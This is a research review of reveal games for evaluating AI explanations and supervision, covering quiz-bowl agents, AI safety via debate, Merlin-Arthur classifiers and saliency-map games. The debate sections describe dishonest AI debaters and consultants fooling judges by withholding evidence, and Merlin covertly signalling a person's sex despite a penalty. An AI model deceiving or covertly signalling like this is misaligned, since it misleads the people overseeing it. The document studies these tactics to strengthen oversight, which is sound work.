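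Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. After each correct answer, the team got a three-part bonus question. The humans agreed on an answer to each part, saw two agents' answers with explanations, and could then change theirs. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When their first answer was wrong and one agent agreed with it, they failed to switch to the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time, evidently because the agreement made them more confident in their mistake.

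Gor and colleagues also looked at which features of an explanation correlated with a correct answer and which correlated with people choosing that explanation. Signs that the agent had understood the question and reasoned coherently were good predictors of a correct answer. People were more likely to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Whether the explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question was the only leading feature for both.

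The 2026 edition of the contest, QANTA, added photographs, maps and diagrams to the clues, according to TRAILS's *QANTA 2026*. Under QANTA's *Human Rules*, that edition also gives a team 10 points for each part of a bonus question it answers correctly without looking at the agents' output, and 5 if it looks first. Looking therefore raises a team's expected score only if it more than doubles the team's chance of being right. At the success rates in Gor and colleagues' matches, a team would average about 4.3 points per part if it never looked and 4.1 if it always did. The best strategy is to look only when unsure, so each decision to look also records the team's confidence.

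### What is different about text

Sentences often depend on what came before, unlike patches of a photograph, which look the same whichever is revealed first. The second sentence of the *Magic Flute* question begins "That character in this opera", which makes little sense without the first. Within a sentence, order doesn't always matter so much. For example, the words "inventor", "relativity", "special" and "general" suggest Einstein in any order. Rodriguez and colleagues tested a program that ignored word order, and by the end of a question it was slightly more accurate than BERT, a language model that uses word order.

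A half-read sentence can also mislead. In one of Gor and colleagues' matches, a question began by describing a work with "a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat and pink". An agent interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a reliable confidence measure should rise with every useful hint. This is sensible on average, but a player who already suspected Christ would have been right to become less confident after hearing about the top hat. A revealer who chose where to stop quoting could cause such mistakes on purpose.

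The biggest difference from Peekaboom is that the writer of a quiz question fixes the order of the clues and puts the least helpful ones first, whereas Peekaboom's revealers usually open the most telling part of the image first. A correct guess after little has been revealed can mean in Peekaboom that the revealer chose well, but in quiz bowl it usually means that the guesser knew something obscure. The order of the clues reflects the writer's opinion of their difficulty, which the players' answers can only confirm or contradict.

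A fixed order also limits what researchers can learn from the records. Five sentences can form 31 combinations, but players see only five of them: the first sentence, the first two, and so on. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the fourth sentence would have been enough without the first three. They could find out by writing sentences that make sense on their own and shuffling them for each player. But the easiest clue would then come first in a fifth of the rounds, and most of those rounds would end before the player saw another.

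## What happens when a player reveals parts in order to mislead?

In most of the games so far, the revealer and the guesser win together, so the revealer has good reason to show parts that point to the right answer. Even in competitive labelling games, players only race each other or block each other's words. A revealer who gains from a wrong answer can mislead the guesser even when every part shown is genuine.

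Suppose a photograph shows a husky in the snow, wearing a collar, with a sledge behind it. A player who scores if the guesser types "wolf" reveals some snow, a patch of grey fur and a pointed ear. These parts are all really in the photograph, and "wolf" is a sensible guess from them. An opposing player who scores if the guesser types "dog" can counter this by revealing the collar.

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) tests how much one selected sentence can sway people's answers to exam questions about short passages. Each question had four possible answers. For each answer, right or wrong, a program picked the sentence in the passage that best supported it, and people answered after reading only that sentence. People chose a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time without any sentence, and 31.1% of the time after reading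 one picked to support it. Sentences picked to support the right answer raised its share from 52.5% to 74.6%. A single sentence quoted from the passage can therefore nearly double how often people choose a wrong answer, although the right answer is still much easier to support. The exam writers had made the wrong answers plausible, which probably made people easier to mislead.

### The pixel debate game

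To help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two systems argue for different answers while a person judges. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they tested with a reveal game.

Two programs see a handwritten digit that the judge can't see. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time, which must contain ink, until four or six are visible. The judge is a network that Irving and colleagues trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen ink pixels. The player whose digit gets the higher score from the judge wins. To plan each move, the programs tried out 10,000 continuations on the judge, so both played close to their best.

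| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar free to switch | Honest player wins, liar commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar was free to switch digits during the game, any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the liar. The honest player had to rule out nine digits with two or three pixels, while the liar could start by suggesting a 3 and end by suggesting an 8. If the liar had to name the 8 at the start, the honest player could use every pixel to show places where an 8 would have no ink. The liar could still choose the most promising lie, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the picture as a loss for the honest player if any lie succeeded.

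An honest player would presumably do even better without an opponent. But a dishonest player without one would do great damage, and the judge cannot tell which kind it is facing.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passes easily for an 8 because most of its ink lies where an 8 would also have ink. The honest player could have refuted the lie by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules prohibited revealing blank spots. Irving and colleagues suspected that this rule explained the pattern. A game with an opponent should therefore also let players reveal what is absent.

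OpenAI also made a website where people could play a version with photographs of cats and dogs. The two debaters can say anything and draw rectangles, but each may reveal only one pixel per game. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and the honest player says that a small rectangle contains its green eye. The liar replies that the green is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that grass would continue to the edge of the rectangle, and soon the two disagree about the colour of a particular pixel. Whoever is right can win by revealing it, so a player who leaves it covered has in effect conceded the point. The option to reveal one pixel can therefore deter many false claims. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when both debaters knew how to play, but they played informally and gave no figures.

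### A classifier with a helper and a deceiver

The judge in the pixel game didn't change during play. If a judge and a helpful revealer instead learn together, they can develop a private code. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, give an example in which pictures of boats and islands all contain both sea and sky. The revealer shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The judge learns the code and is always right, although neither patch shows whether the picture contains a boat.

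One remedy is to add a second revealer. Merlin tries to lead the classifier, Arthur, to the right answer, and Morgana tries to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur sees one part at a time, doesn't know who sent it, and may answer "don't know". Suppose Merlin and Arthur use sea as a code for boats and sky as a code for another class. Morgana can then mislead Arthur by showing the sky from a boat picture, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to reveal something that only boats have, such as a hull.

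Two error rates measure how well this has worked. The completeness error $\varepsilon_c$ is the share of pictures on which Arthur fails to give the right class from the part Merlin reveals. The soundness error $\varepsilon_s$ is the share on which Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class. "Don't know" counts as an error with Merlin but not with Morgana. Each rate is for whichever of the two classes Arthur does worse on.

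What a researcher wants to know is how informative Merlin's parts are. Write $c(x)$ for the true class of picture $x$ and $M(y)$ for the part Merlin reveals of picture $y$. The precision of Merlin's choices is

$$\Pr(M) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,P_x\big(c(x)=c(y) \mid M(y)\subseteq x\big)\big].$$

In words, take the part Merlin revealed, find all the pictures that contain it, and work out what share of them belong to the same class. A patch of sea scores 50% and a hull scores close to 100%. This is hard to measure directly, because a large patch of a photograph rarely appears in any other photograph. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the error rates set a minimum:

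$$\Pr(M) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+\kappa\,\alpha^{-1}B^{-1}\varepsilon_s}.$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The number $\alpha$ compares the revealers' skill. It is 0.5 if Morgana, given a picture that contains one of Merlin's convincing parts, is half as likely as Merlin to convince Arthur. The number $\kappa$ describes an awkward property of the pictures, explained below. If the classes are equally common, a picture's class carries one bit of information, and the minimum precision also gives a minimum for how much of that bit Merlin's part supplies. With both error rates at 5%, the guarantee depends heavily on $\kappa$ and $\alpha$:

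| $\kappa$ | $\alpha$ | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 71% | 0.13 bits |
| 6 | 0.5 | 56% | 0.01 bits |

An example with six different fish, six different fruits and fourteen pictures shows where $\kappa$ comes from. In the first class, six pictures each show a single fish and one shows all six fruits. In the second, six pictures each show a single fruit and one shows all six fish. Merlin reveals a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur classifies twelve of the fourteen pictures correctly. Morgana can fool him only on the two pictures with six objects. Arthur's error rate is only 1/7 with either player, yet any particular fish appears once in each class, so it gives no evidence about a picture's class. Here $\kappa$ is 6, because the fish are spread over six pictures in one class and all appear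 in a single picture in the other.

Nobody can currently check that $\kappa$ is small for a real collection of photographs. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find such patterns even where they exist. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, acknowledge that neither $\kappa$ nor $\alpha$ can in general be estimated from data, and they use the bound to motivate their method without measuring it. They also found that games over raw pixels are hard to train on large pictures and produce masks that people struggle to read. Their revealers choose from a list of recognisable concepts instead.

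Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, where small parts recur and precision can be measured by counting. The measured precision was always above the minimum that the bound gives for modest assumed values of $\kappa$ and $\alpha$. The two were close when Merlin revealed many pixels, but the guarantee weakened sharply when he revealed very few, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the digits. This makes the bound less useful for reveal games, which try to show as little as possible.

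In another experiment, the researchers tried to make Merlin hide the reason for a decision. They trained a classifier on census data to accept men and reject women, let Merlin reveal one fact about each person, and penalised Merlin for revealing the person's sex. They had first removed marital status and family relationship from the data, because Merlin could have used them to signal sex. When Arthur didn't have to withstand Morgana, Merlin signalled sex by revealing education for men and working hours for women. Merlin revealed the person's sex despite the penalty when Arthur did have to withstand Morgana. A heavier penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45% and the classifier no longer discriminated.

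The guarantee covers how informative a part is in a given collection, not whether it is a sensible reason. The source tag on the horse pictures would pass if it appeared mostly on pictures of horses. But Arthur sees only what is revealed, so the tag would be visible. The guarantee holds only for classifiers trained in this way, and the method can't be used to find an existing model's reasons.

It also matters that Arthur judges each player's part separately. Suppose the input is two consecutive numbers, such as 3 and 4, and Arthur has to say whether the odd one is the smaller. One number alone doesn't settle this, but Merlin and Arthur can agree that Merlin always reveals the smaller. In a debate, Arthur sees both players' parts together, so Morgana can't mislead him by revealing the 4, which would only complete the pair. If Arthur saw only Morgana's 4, he would assume the pair was 4 and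 5 and answer incorrectly. Wäldchen and colleagues use a version of this example to show that debate can't give the same guarantee without further assumptions.

### Quoting from a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the hidden input was a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw a difficult question about the story and two possible answers. Two debaters who had read the story each argued for one answer. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could quote selectively but couldn't invent quotations.

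The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. If $p$ was the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ the number of extra rounds, the judge scored

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1, and a perfect score was 0. Because of the logarithm, judges do best by reporting the probability they actually believe, and the deduction discourages them from prolonging the debate until they have read most of the story.

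For comparison, Michael and colleagues ran "consultancies", in which the judge questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. All the players were people, and many were from New York University's debating team.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge correct | 84% | 74% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
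| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, usually by withholding the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate could quote. Judges of consultancies would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. The comparison with debate isn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies began about four months after the debates and the group of players changed. Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 played the experts (78% against 80%), mainly because GPT-4 was bad at quoting and lying.

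A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) improved GPT-4-Turbo's arguments by generating sixteen versions of each and keeping the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and answers. With another language model as judge, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to fewer. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

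Khan and colleagues stress that these results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could simply make up a different story.

### Newer results with human judges

Later experiments used no hidden text and asked judges about topics on which they already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. People with sceptical views gained less.

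The gains in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) are less secure than the title suggests. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate judges had started below chance, so they would have improved even by switching to random answers. The percentages imply 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups of judges voted and each vote was weighted by confidence. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

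*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) restored a fixed set of facts but let each side choose among them. In its debates, 369 people decided which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. Each side opened with true facts selected to favour its case. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to be wordier, less logical, heavier on jargon or more reliant on first impressions. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of judges could tell which side's speeches had been rewritten. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so typical rhetoric may have less effect.

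Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this an effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the difference could equally mean that two stories were easier than the other two. Average accuracy was barely above chance. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, so it might help to make judges look at the evidence before the arguments.

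These judges did much worse than those in the earlier experiments, who scored 84% and 88%. The earlier debaters could settle a dispute by revealing a passage that nobody could deny, though the topics and judges also differed.

### What an opponent adds and costs

A correct answer is stronger evidence that the revealed parts support it when an opponent has tried to mislead the guesser. If a guesser still says "dog" after an opponent has tried to make the husky look like a wolf, the parts supporting "dog" were enough to outweigh the best available counterevidence. Opponents can also expose omissions without revealing much of the input. When Perez and colleagues had programs compete by selecting sentences that supported rival answers, people could answer accurately from about 20% of the passage.

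However, the misleading player's patches don't belong in an importance map of a dog, because that player chose them to hide the dog. Researchers would have to store them separately, as a record of what the picture can be mistaken for. The guesser also has to see both players' cases, so exposures would rise and wouldn't be comparable with those from a cooperative game.

Debate takes a lot of human time. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of people's time for 6,476 judgements, or at least nine minutes each, even though programs did the debating. A round of Peekaboom took about 55 seconds of human time in total. Human debaters would add two more people to every session, and they would need skill. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round,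 before either side could answer the other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that persuasion contests demand too much of a weak judge. It has the two sides work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check.

For ordinary pictures, the shared score already gives the revealer a reason to be honest, so an opponent would mostly slow the game down. The extra time is easier to justify when the revealer may gain from a wrong answer, when the revealer and guesser are programs that learned together, or when players are testing a stated reason for a model's output. Even then, a designer could add the opponent to only a random sample of rounds, much as Peekaboom mixed in seed images, to estimate how often rounds without an opponent give wrong results.

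## Can a reveal game show which explanation methods people understand?

In Peekaboom, a person decides which parts of the picture the guesser sees. A program can instead reveal the parts that a saliency map scores highest. If people recognise objects sooner from one method's maps than from another's, researchers can rank the methods without asking anyone which map looks better. But a map that helps people recognise the object can still fail to show what the model relied on, which is what a saliency map is supposed to do.

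### A saliency map as the revealer

*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) compared four explanation methods in this way (XAI is short for explainable AI). All four use gradients, the measure of sensitivity behind the neural harmonizer. A plain gradient map shows the gradient for every pixel and tends to look noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture several times and averages the resulting maps. Guided backpropagation works backwards through only the active units of the network, which brings out edges. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that still records where things are in the picture, a coarse grid of typically seven cells by seven. It scores the cells and stretches the grid back to full size, so its maps are smooth blobs.

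The researchers applied these methods to ResNet-50, using 300 pictures of food and 950 of animals. A worker first saw the 5% of pixels that the map ranked highest, along with the right label, several wrong ones and an "I don't know" button. More pixels appeared until the worker chose the right label. For comparison, some rounds revealed pixels in random order. About 3,200 workers took part, earning 50 cents or 40 yen for twenty rounds. Ten workers judged each combination of picture and method.

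Lu and colleagues then plotted accuracy against exposure and calculated the area under the curve. If $a_i$ is the share of correct answers at exposure $r_i$, with exposures running from $r_1 = 0$ to $r_n = 1$, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_{i-1})(a_i + a_{i-1}).$$

Suppose there are only three points: nobody recognises a blank picture, 60% of people recognise it at 20% exposure, and everyone recognises it at full exposure. The area is

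$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)(0.6+0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)(1+0.6) = 0.06 + 0.64 = 0.70.$$

If only 20% of people had recognised it at 20% exposure, the area would be 0.50, so a higher score means earlier recognition. But the first fifth of the exposure range contributes only 0.06 of the 0.70, so the score is not very sensitive to differences at the smallest exposures, where a good map should help most.

Lu and colleagues also ran automated tests in which a network replaced the guesser. In the "keep" test, the network receives only the top-ranked pixels, and a higher score is better. The "remove" test deletes those pixels first, which should make the network's accuracy fall sharply, so a low score is good.

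| Order of pixels | People, food | People, animals | Keep test, food | Remove test, food (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.669 | 0.159 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 | 0.265 | 0.072 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.608 | 0.316 | 0.087 |
| Random | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.136 | 0.140 |

People did best with Grad-CAM on both collections, by a wide margin on food and a narrow one on animals. But in the remove test, Grad-CAM came last on food, behind even the random order. Removing random pixels lowered the network's accuracy more than removing the ones Grad-CAM ranked highest. Lu and colleagues suspect that removing many scattered pixels acts like adding noise, which can cause a network to make errors whether or not those pixels mattered.

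They concluded that the keep test came closest to people. This is unsurprising, since the keep test is the same game with a different guesser. Its lead is also small. It swapped one pair of adjacent methods in the human ranking on each collection, while a version of the remove test that retrains the network on the altered pictures made one such swap on food and two on animals. Four methods and a random order are too few to separate the tests convincingly.

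Lu and colleagues treated the human ranking as the truth when judging the automated tests. That makes sense if the aim is to find maps from which people can recognise things. But if the human ranking and the remove test disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong about what the network relied on.

Far fewer judgements would have produced nearly the same human ranking. When the researchers used about 1,900 judgements instead of 62,500, an average of 0.3 per combination of picture and method, the ranking on food stayed the same. On animals, only SmoothGrad and the plain gradient changed places. Workers varied a lot in how much they needed to see, especially for food, which the researchers attributed to cultural differences. Since the program assigned rounds at random, this variation affected all the methods alike.

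### Eye into AI

*Getting Playful with Explainable AI* (2020) proposed turning such tests into a multiplayer game with a purpose, in which players would both select and interpret explanations. In *Eye into AI* (2023), Morrison, Jain and colleagues built a single-player version and tested it with 50 paid players and 39 photographs. They used it to compare Grad-CAM with two other methods of explaining GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network.

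LIME divides a picture into segments and fits a simple model that approximates how each segment affects the network's answer. It then ranks the segments by their weight in that model. Feature visualisation generates an artificial image that strongly activates one of the network's neurons, instead of showing part of the original picture. The game showed these images for the neurons that contributed most to the network's answer.

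In the explainer round, a player saw a photograph and ten pieces of an explanation in random order. Five were the explanation method's highest-ranked pieces and five were its lowest-ranked. The player picked four to help a future player guess the picture, with the most helpful first. In the guesser round, the player saw one piece of an explanation and got another every ten seconds, up to four. Players could guess as often as they liked, and earlier correct answers earned more points. For LIME and Grad-CAM, each piece was about a tenth of the picture.

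Every player also guessed from a random baseline for each method. The baseline was a set of random segments for LIME and the map of a different photograph for Grad-CAM. A player might, for example, see the parts of a parrot photograph that lay under the hot spots from a bell pepper photograph. Morrison and colleagues criticised Lu and colleagues for using one random baseline for all their methods, because the way a method presents its pieces might help people guess even when the pieces are wrong.

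After seeing one piece, 54% of players answered correctly with Grad-CAM and 36% with LIME, compared with 8% and 6% for their baselines. The Grad-CAM result is more convincing than Lu and colleagues' comparison with scattered pixels because the baseline here was also a blob, so the blob's position must have mattered. Once players had seen up to four pieces, the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was no longer statistically significant, probably because up to 40% of the picture was visible by then.

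Feature visualisation did much worse. Ten of the 50 players eventually guessed correctly, compared with one for its baseline, and Morrison and colleagues found no significant difference between the two ($p = 0.09$). Their test may understate the difference because it ranked the results of all six conditions together. In a direct comparison of ten successes with one, chance alone would produce such a gap about 1% of the time. People may get a little information from these images, though one player complained that the hints for a strawberry looked like "colorful paintings of animals".

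In the explainer round, 86% of the pieces that players chose for Grad-CAM were among those the method ranked highest. The figures were 68.5% for LIME and 59% for feature visualisation, where random choices would have given 50%. The game didn't pass these choices on to guessers, so it can't show whether players chose more helpful pieces than the methods did.

Players seem to have enjoyed the game. Of those surveyed, 70% said they would like to keep playing, although the same share didn't consider themselves knowledgeable about AI. The players were also paid, and half of them received a bonus for their score.

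### Do people choose better parts than a model?

Zhang, Singh and colleagues had already passed people's choices on to guessers in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (2019). They cut 300 pictures into 50 segments each. Sixty-eight workers clicked on the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. Another 309 workers then tried to name the object as segments appeared one at a time, either in the first group's combined order or in order of importance for one of three networks. The networks' orders came from SHAP, an explanation method that divides credit for a network's answer among the segments.

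Within the first five segments, guessers recognised 33 pictures with the human order, 62 with the order from the network Inception-ResNet-V2, and 21 and 16 with the orders from the other two networks. By the end, the human order had produced the fewest correct answers, 217 out of 300.

Zhang and colleagues found that people mostly picked segments of the object itself, while the networks' orders also included its surroundings. For a picture of women in kimonos, people chose the cloth, but the faces and hands made the answer easier to guess. Boom might still have matched or beaten the network, because the people who picked the segments, unlike Boom, didn't know that anyone would have to guess from them and got no feedback from wrong guesses. Zhang and colleagues deliberately didn't tell them this purpose and suggested testing whether knowing it would change people's choices.

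SHAP produced the orders for all three networks, so the large differences between them must come from the networks or from how well SHAP worked on each. Exposure depends on the picture, the model, the explanation method and the guesser, so a method that ranks first with one network may not rank first with another.

### Finding the object or explaining the model

Using the notation from before, let $S_m(r)$ be the share $r$ of the picture that method $m$ ranks highest. The exposure at which guesser $g$ succeeds is

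$$r^*(m) = \min\{\,r : g(x_{S_m(r)}) = w\,\}.$$

The model affects this number only by changing which parts the method ranks highest. A program that ignored the model and located the object would do very well.

Suppose one method's map for the horse classifier highlights the horse and another's highlights the source tag. Players given the first map say "horse" almost immediately, while those given the second see a line of small print and can't tell what the picture shows. The game would rank the first map far above the second, even though the second correctly shows what the classifier relies on.

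Lu and colleagues acknowledged that a network may recognise an aeroplane by the sky behind it, which people probably don't do. They argued that only people can judge whether an explanation is interpretable to people. This is a fair defence of using the game to test whether people can use the revealed parts. But it also means that the game can't show whether a map is faithful to the model, which requires tests that change the input or the model.

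Earlier research showed that some gradient-based maps barely change when random numbers replace the network's parameters. Such a map mostly reflects the picture. A player could recognise a cat from its outline just as easily if the network had never learned what a cat is, so exposure would not reveal the problem.

Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, provide some evidence that very different maps can do equally well. They used 102 pictures from 17 categories and revealed more of a picture every four seconds. Some rounds followed human maps from ClickMe. Others followed layer-wise relevance propagation, or occlusion, which slides a black patch over the picture and records how much the network's confidence drops. A fourth set came from ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with examples it has learned. In 3,836 rounds, the results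 were:

| Source of the map | Pictures recognised | Average pixels revealed |
|---|---|---|
| ClickMe players | 81% | 3,007 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 84% | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |

ProtoPNet's rounds could reveal more of the picture, so its higher recognition rate doesn't clearly show that its explanations are better. The maps from relevance propagation correlated only weakly with the human maps, and those from the other two methods often didn't correlate with them at all. People could evidently recognise the objects from different parts, as expected if a picture contains many regions that are each sufficient for recognition.

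Dawoud and colleagues reasoned that if a method communicates the model's decision well, it should do as well as the human maps. This holds only if the model relies on parts that people also find informative, and the horse classifier did not. They acknowledge that revealing only the top 10–15% of a picture may hide "Clever Hans" behaviour, in which a model gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue such as the source tag. Raising the limit wouldn't fully solve this, because if the horse ranks first and the tag second, the player names the horse and the round ends before the tag appears.

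### The shape of the revealed area

A tenth of a cat picture could be a single patch showing an eye and an ear, or thousands of separate pixels that look like static. People will recognise the patch more easily, even if the scattered pixels describe the network's behaviour more accurately. Lu and colleagues explain Grad-CAM's success this way. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad traced the objects' outlines more precisely, but Grad-CAM's connected regions conveyed more of the original picture with fewer pixels. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore comes from the coarse grid it works on, not from explaining the network better.

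Linsley and colleagues dealt with this problem before they compared ClickMe maps with attention maps in their timed animal test. They rescored each pixel by combining its original importance with its distance from the most important pixel. Both kinds of map then revealed continuous regions, so people's accuracy could no longer depend on whether the visible pixels were scattered. Lu and colleagues' experiment could use the same step, but this step discards fine detail, which may be the main strength of some methods.

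Morrison and colleagues' baselines are another partial solution, because they compare each method with random pieces of a similar shape. A researcher could rank methods by how far they beat their own baselines. In *Eye into AI*, this would still put Grad-CAM first, since it beat its baseline by 46 percentage points after one piece, compared with 30 for LIME. But the baselines are only approximate. Morrison and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to make them, and another design might change the results.

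The outline of the revealed area can also give away the answer. If a map covers a giraffe exactly, a player could recognise the long neck even if the area were filled with grey. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that in automated tests, the shape of the masked area can reveal the class to a network and greatly distort a method's score. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still addresses this problem, adding a test called ROAD that fills in the removed pixels instead of leaving an obvious hole.

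Filling in pixels is less useful in a reveal game, since the guesser is supposed to see only part of the picture. A simpler check would be to show some players the revealed area as a plain grey shape. If 30% of them can name the object from the shape alone, and 40% of players can name it when a method reveals the real pixels, then seeing those pixels added only 10 percentage points.

### What happens when the model is wrong

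Both *Eye into AI* and Zhang and colleagues' experiment used only pictures that the models had classified correctly. The correct name for the object was therefore always the model's answer too, and a correct guess doesn't show whether the explanation helped the player recognize the object or predict the model's answer.

In a pilot study for *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) showed people cut-out parts of photographs of everyday objects. Either LIME or other people had chosen these parts as the reasons for a label, and some of the labels were wrong. Participants identified the object 75.64% of the time when the label was right and 18.52% of the time when it was wrong. Only fifteen people returned their questionnaires, with seven cut-outs each, so these percentages correspond to 59 correct answers out of 78 and 5 out of 27.

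In a normal reveal game, the 18.52% would count as a failure of the explanation, though it could equally be a success. If a network mistakes a bottle opener for a key, a good explanation should show the parts that look like a key, and these may well stop people from seeing a bottle opener. A researcher would have to ask players what the network answered, not what the object was.

Morrison and colleagues recommend both changes for future versions of their game. They would add pictures that the model gets wrong and tell players to "guess which class the AI predicted for this image". Changing the instruction alone would achieve nothing, because whenever the model is right, the correct answer is the same under either instruction. They also suggest studying players' wrong guesses, which might show when a model relies on a misleading cue. For example, one player who saw four LIME segments of broccoli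 guessed lettuce and spinach.

Even with both changes, a player needs experience with the model. If the horse classifier labels a Ferrari as "horse" and the map reveals the source tag, only a player who has seen the tag in many earlier rounds is likely to guess "horse" from the small print. Researchers would therefore have to measure whether players improve over many rounds with the same model.

### A twenty-questions game with an unreliable partner

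Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, built a game called ExAG, short for "Explanation-assisted Guess Which". A program secretly picks one photograph from a set of similar ones. The player can see the whole set and asks questions about the secret picture, such as "How many people?". A question-answering network answers them, but it is sometimes wrong, so the player has to work out which picture would lead it to give those answers.

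The explanations come in several forms. Attention maps show which parts of a picture the network weighted most, and a list names the objects and scenes it detected. The network may also answer five related questions, so that the player can check whether its answers are consistent. In one of Ray and colleagues' examples, the network's answers indicate that the correct picture contains a toilet. One picture clearly shows a toilet, but the explanations suggest that the network also detected one in another picture, where it probably mistook a bathtub or sink for a toilet. The player asks about a sink and correctly picks the second picture.

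In the first experiment, about 60 people in six teams chose from twenty pictures and could buy explanations with points. They won 47% of the 157 games in which they used explanations and 28% of the 49 in which they didn't. Practice may account for part of this difference. Use of explanations rose from 61% of games in the first half of play to 91% in the second, so about 40 of the 49 games without explanations came from the half when players were less experienced. The object list and the related answers also described only the secret picture, so they gave players extra clues that would have helped even if the players had learned nothing about how the network worked.

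The second experiment fixed most of these problems. Sixty-nine workers played 1,469 games with five pictures each, and explanations appeared for every picture in the set. Each worker in the explanation groups got one type of explanation and alternated between five games with it and five without.

| Type of explanation | Games won with it | Games won without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.7% | 64.9% |
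| Related questions and answers | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| All types together | 69.3% | 64.3% |

Including workers who never saw explanations lowers the last figure to 61.9%. Ray and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.1 percentage points relative to the first block of five games. The five-point difference between alternating blocks is probably a better estimate, because it takes more account of practice. The related questions and answers helped most. Attention maps alone had no statistically reliable effect, although they are the closest thing in this game to the saliency maps that Lu and colleagues tested.

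Players rated how helpful each explanation was before they knew whether they had won. They won significantly more often when they had rated the explanations as excellent, so their ratings had some value. Three other workers rated whether the explanations were correct. Explanations these workers considered wrong reduced the players' chances of winning, apparently because players stopped believing correct answers. Explanations the workers considered right did not improve the players' chances overall, but having at least a few of them helped significantly when most of the network's answers were wrong.

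The raters judged whether an explanation fitted the picture, the question and the answer, so these correctness ratings don't measure faithfulness. An explanation that accurately showed the network mistaking a bathtub for a toilet might have received a poor rating, even though a player needs to know about that mistake.

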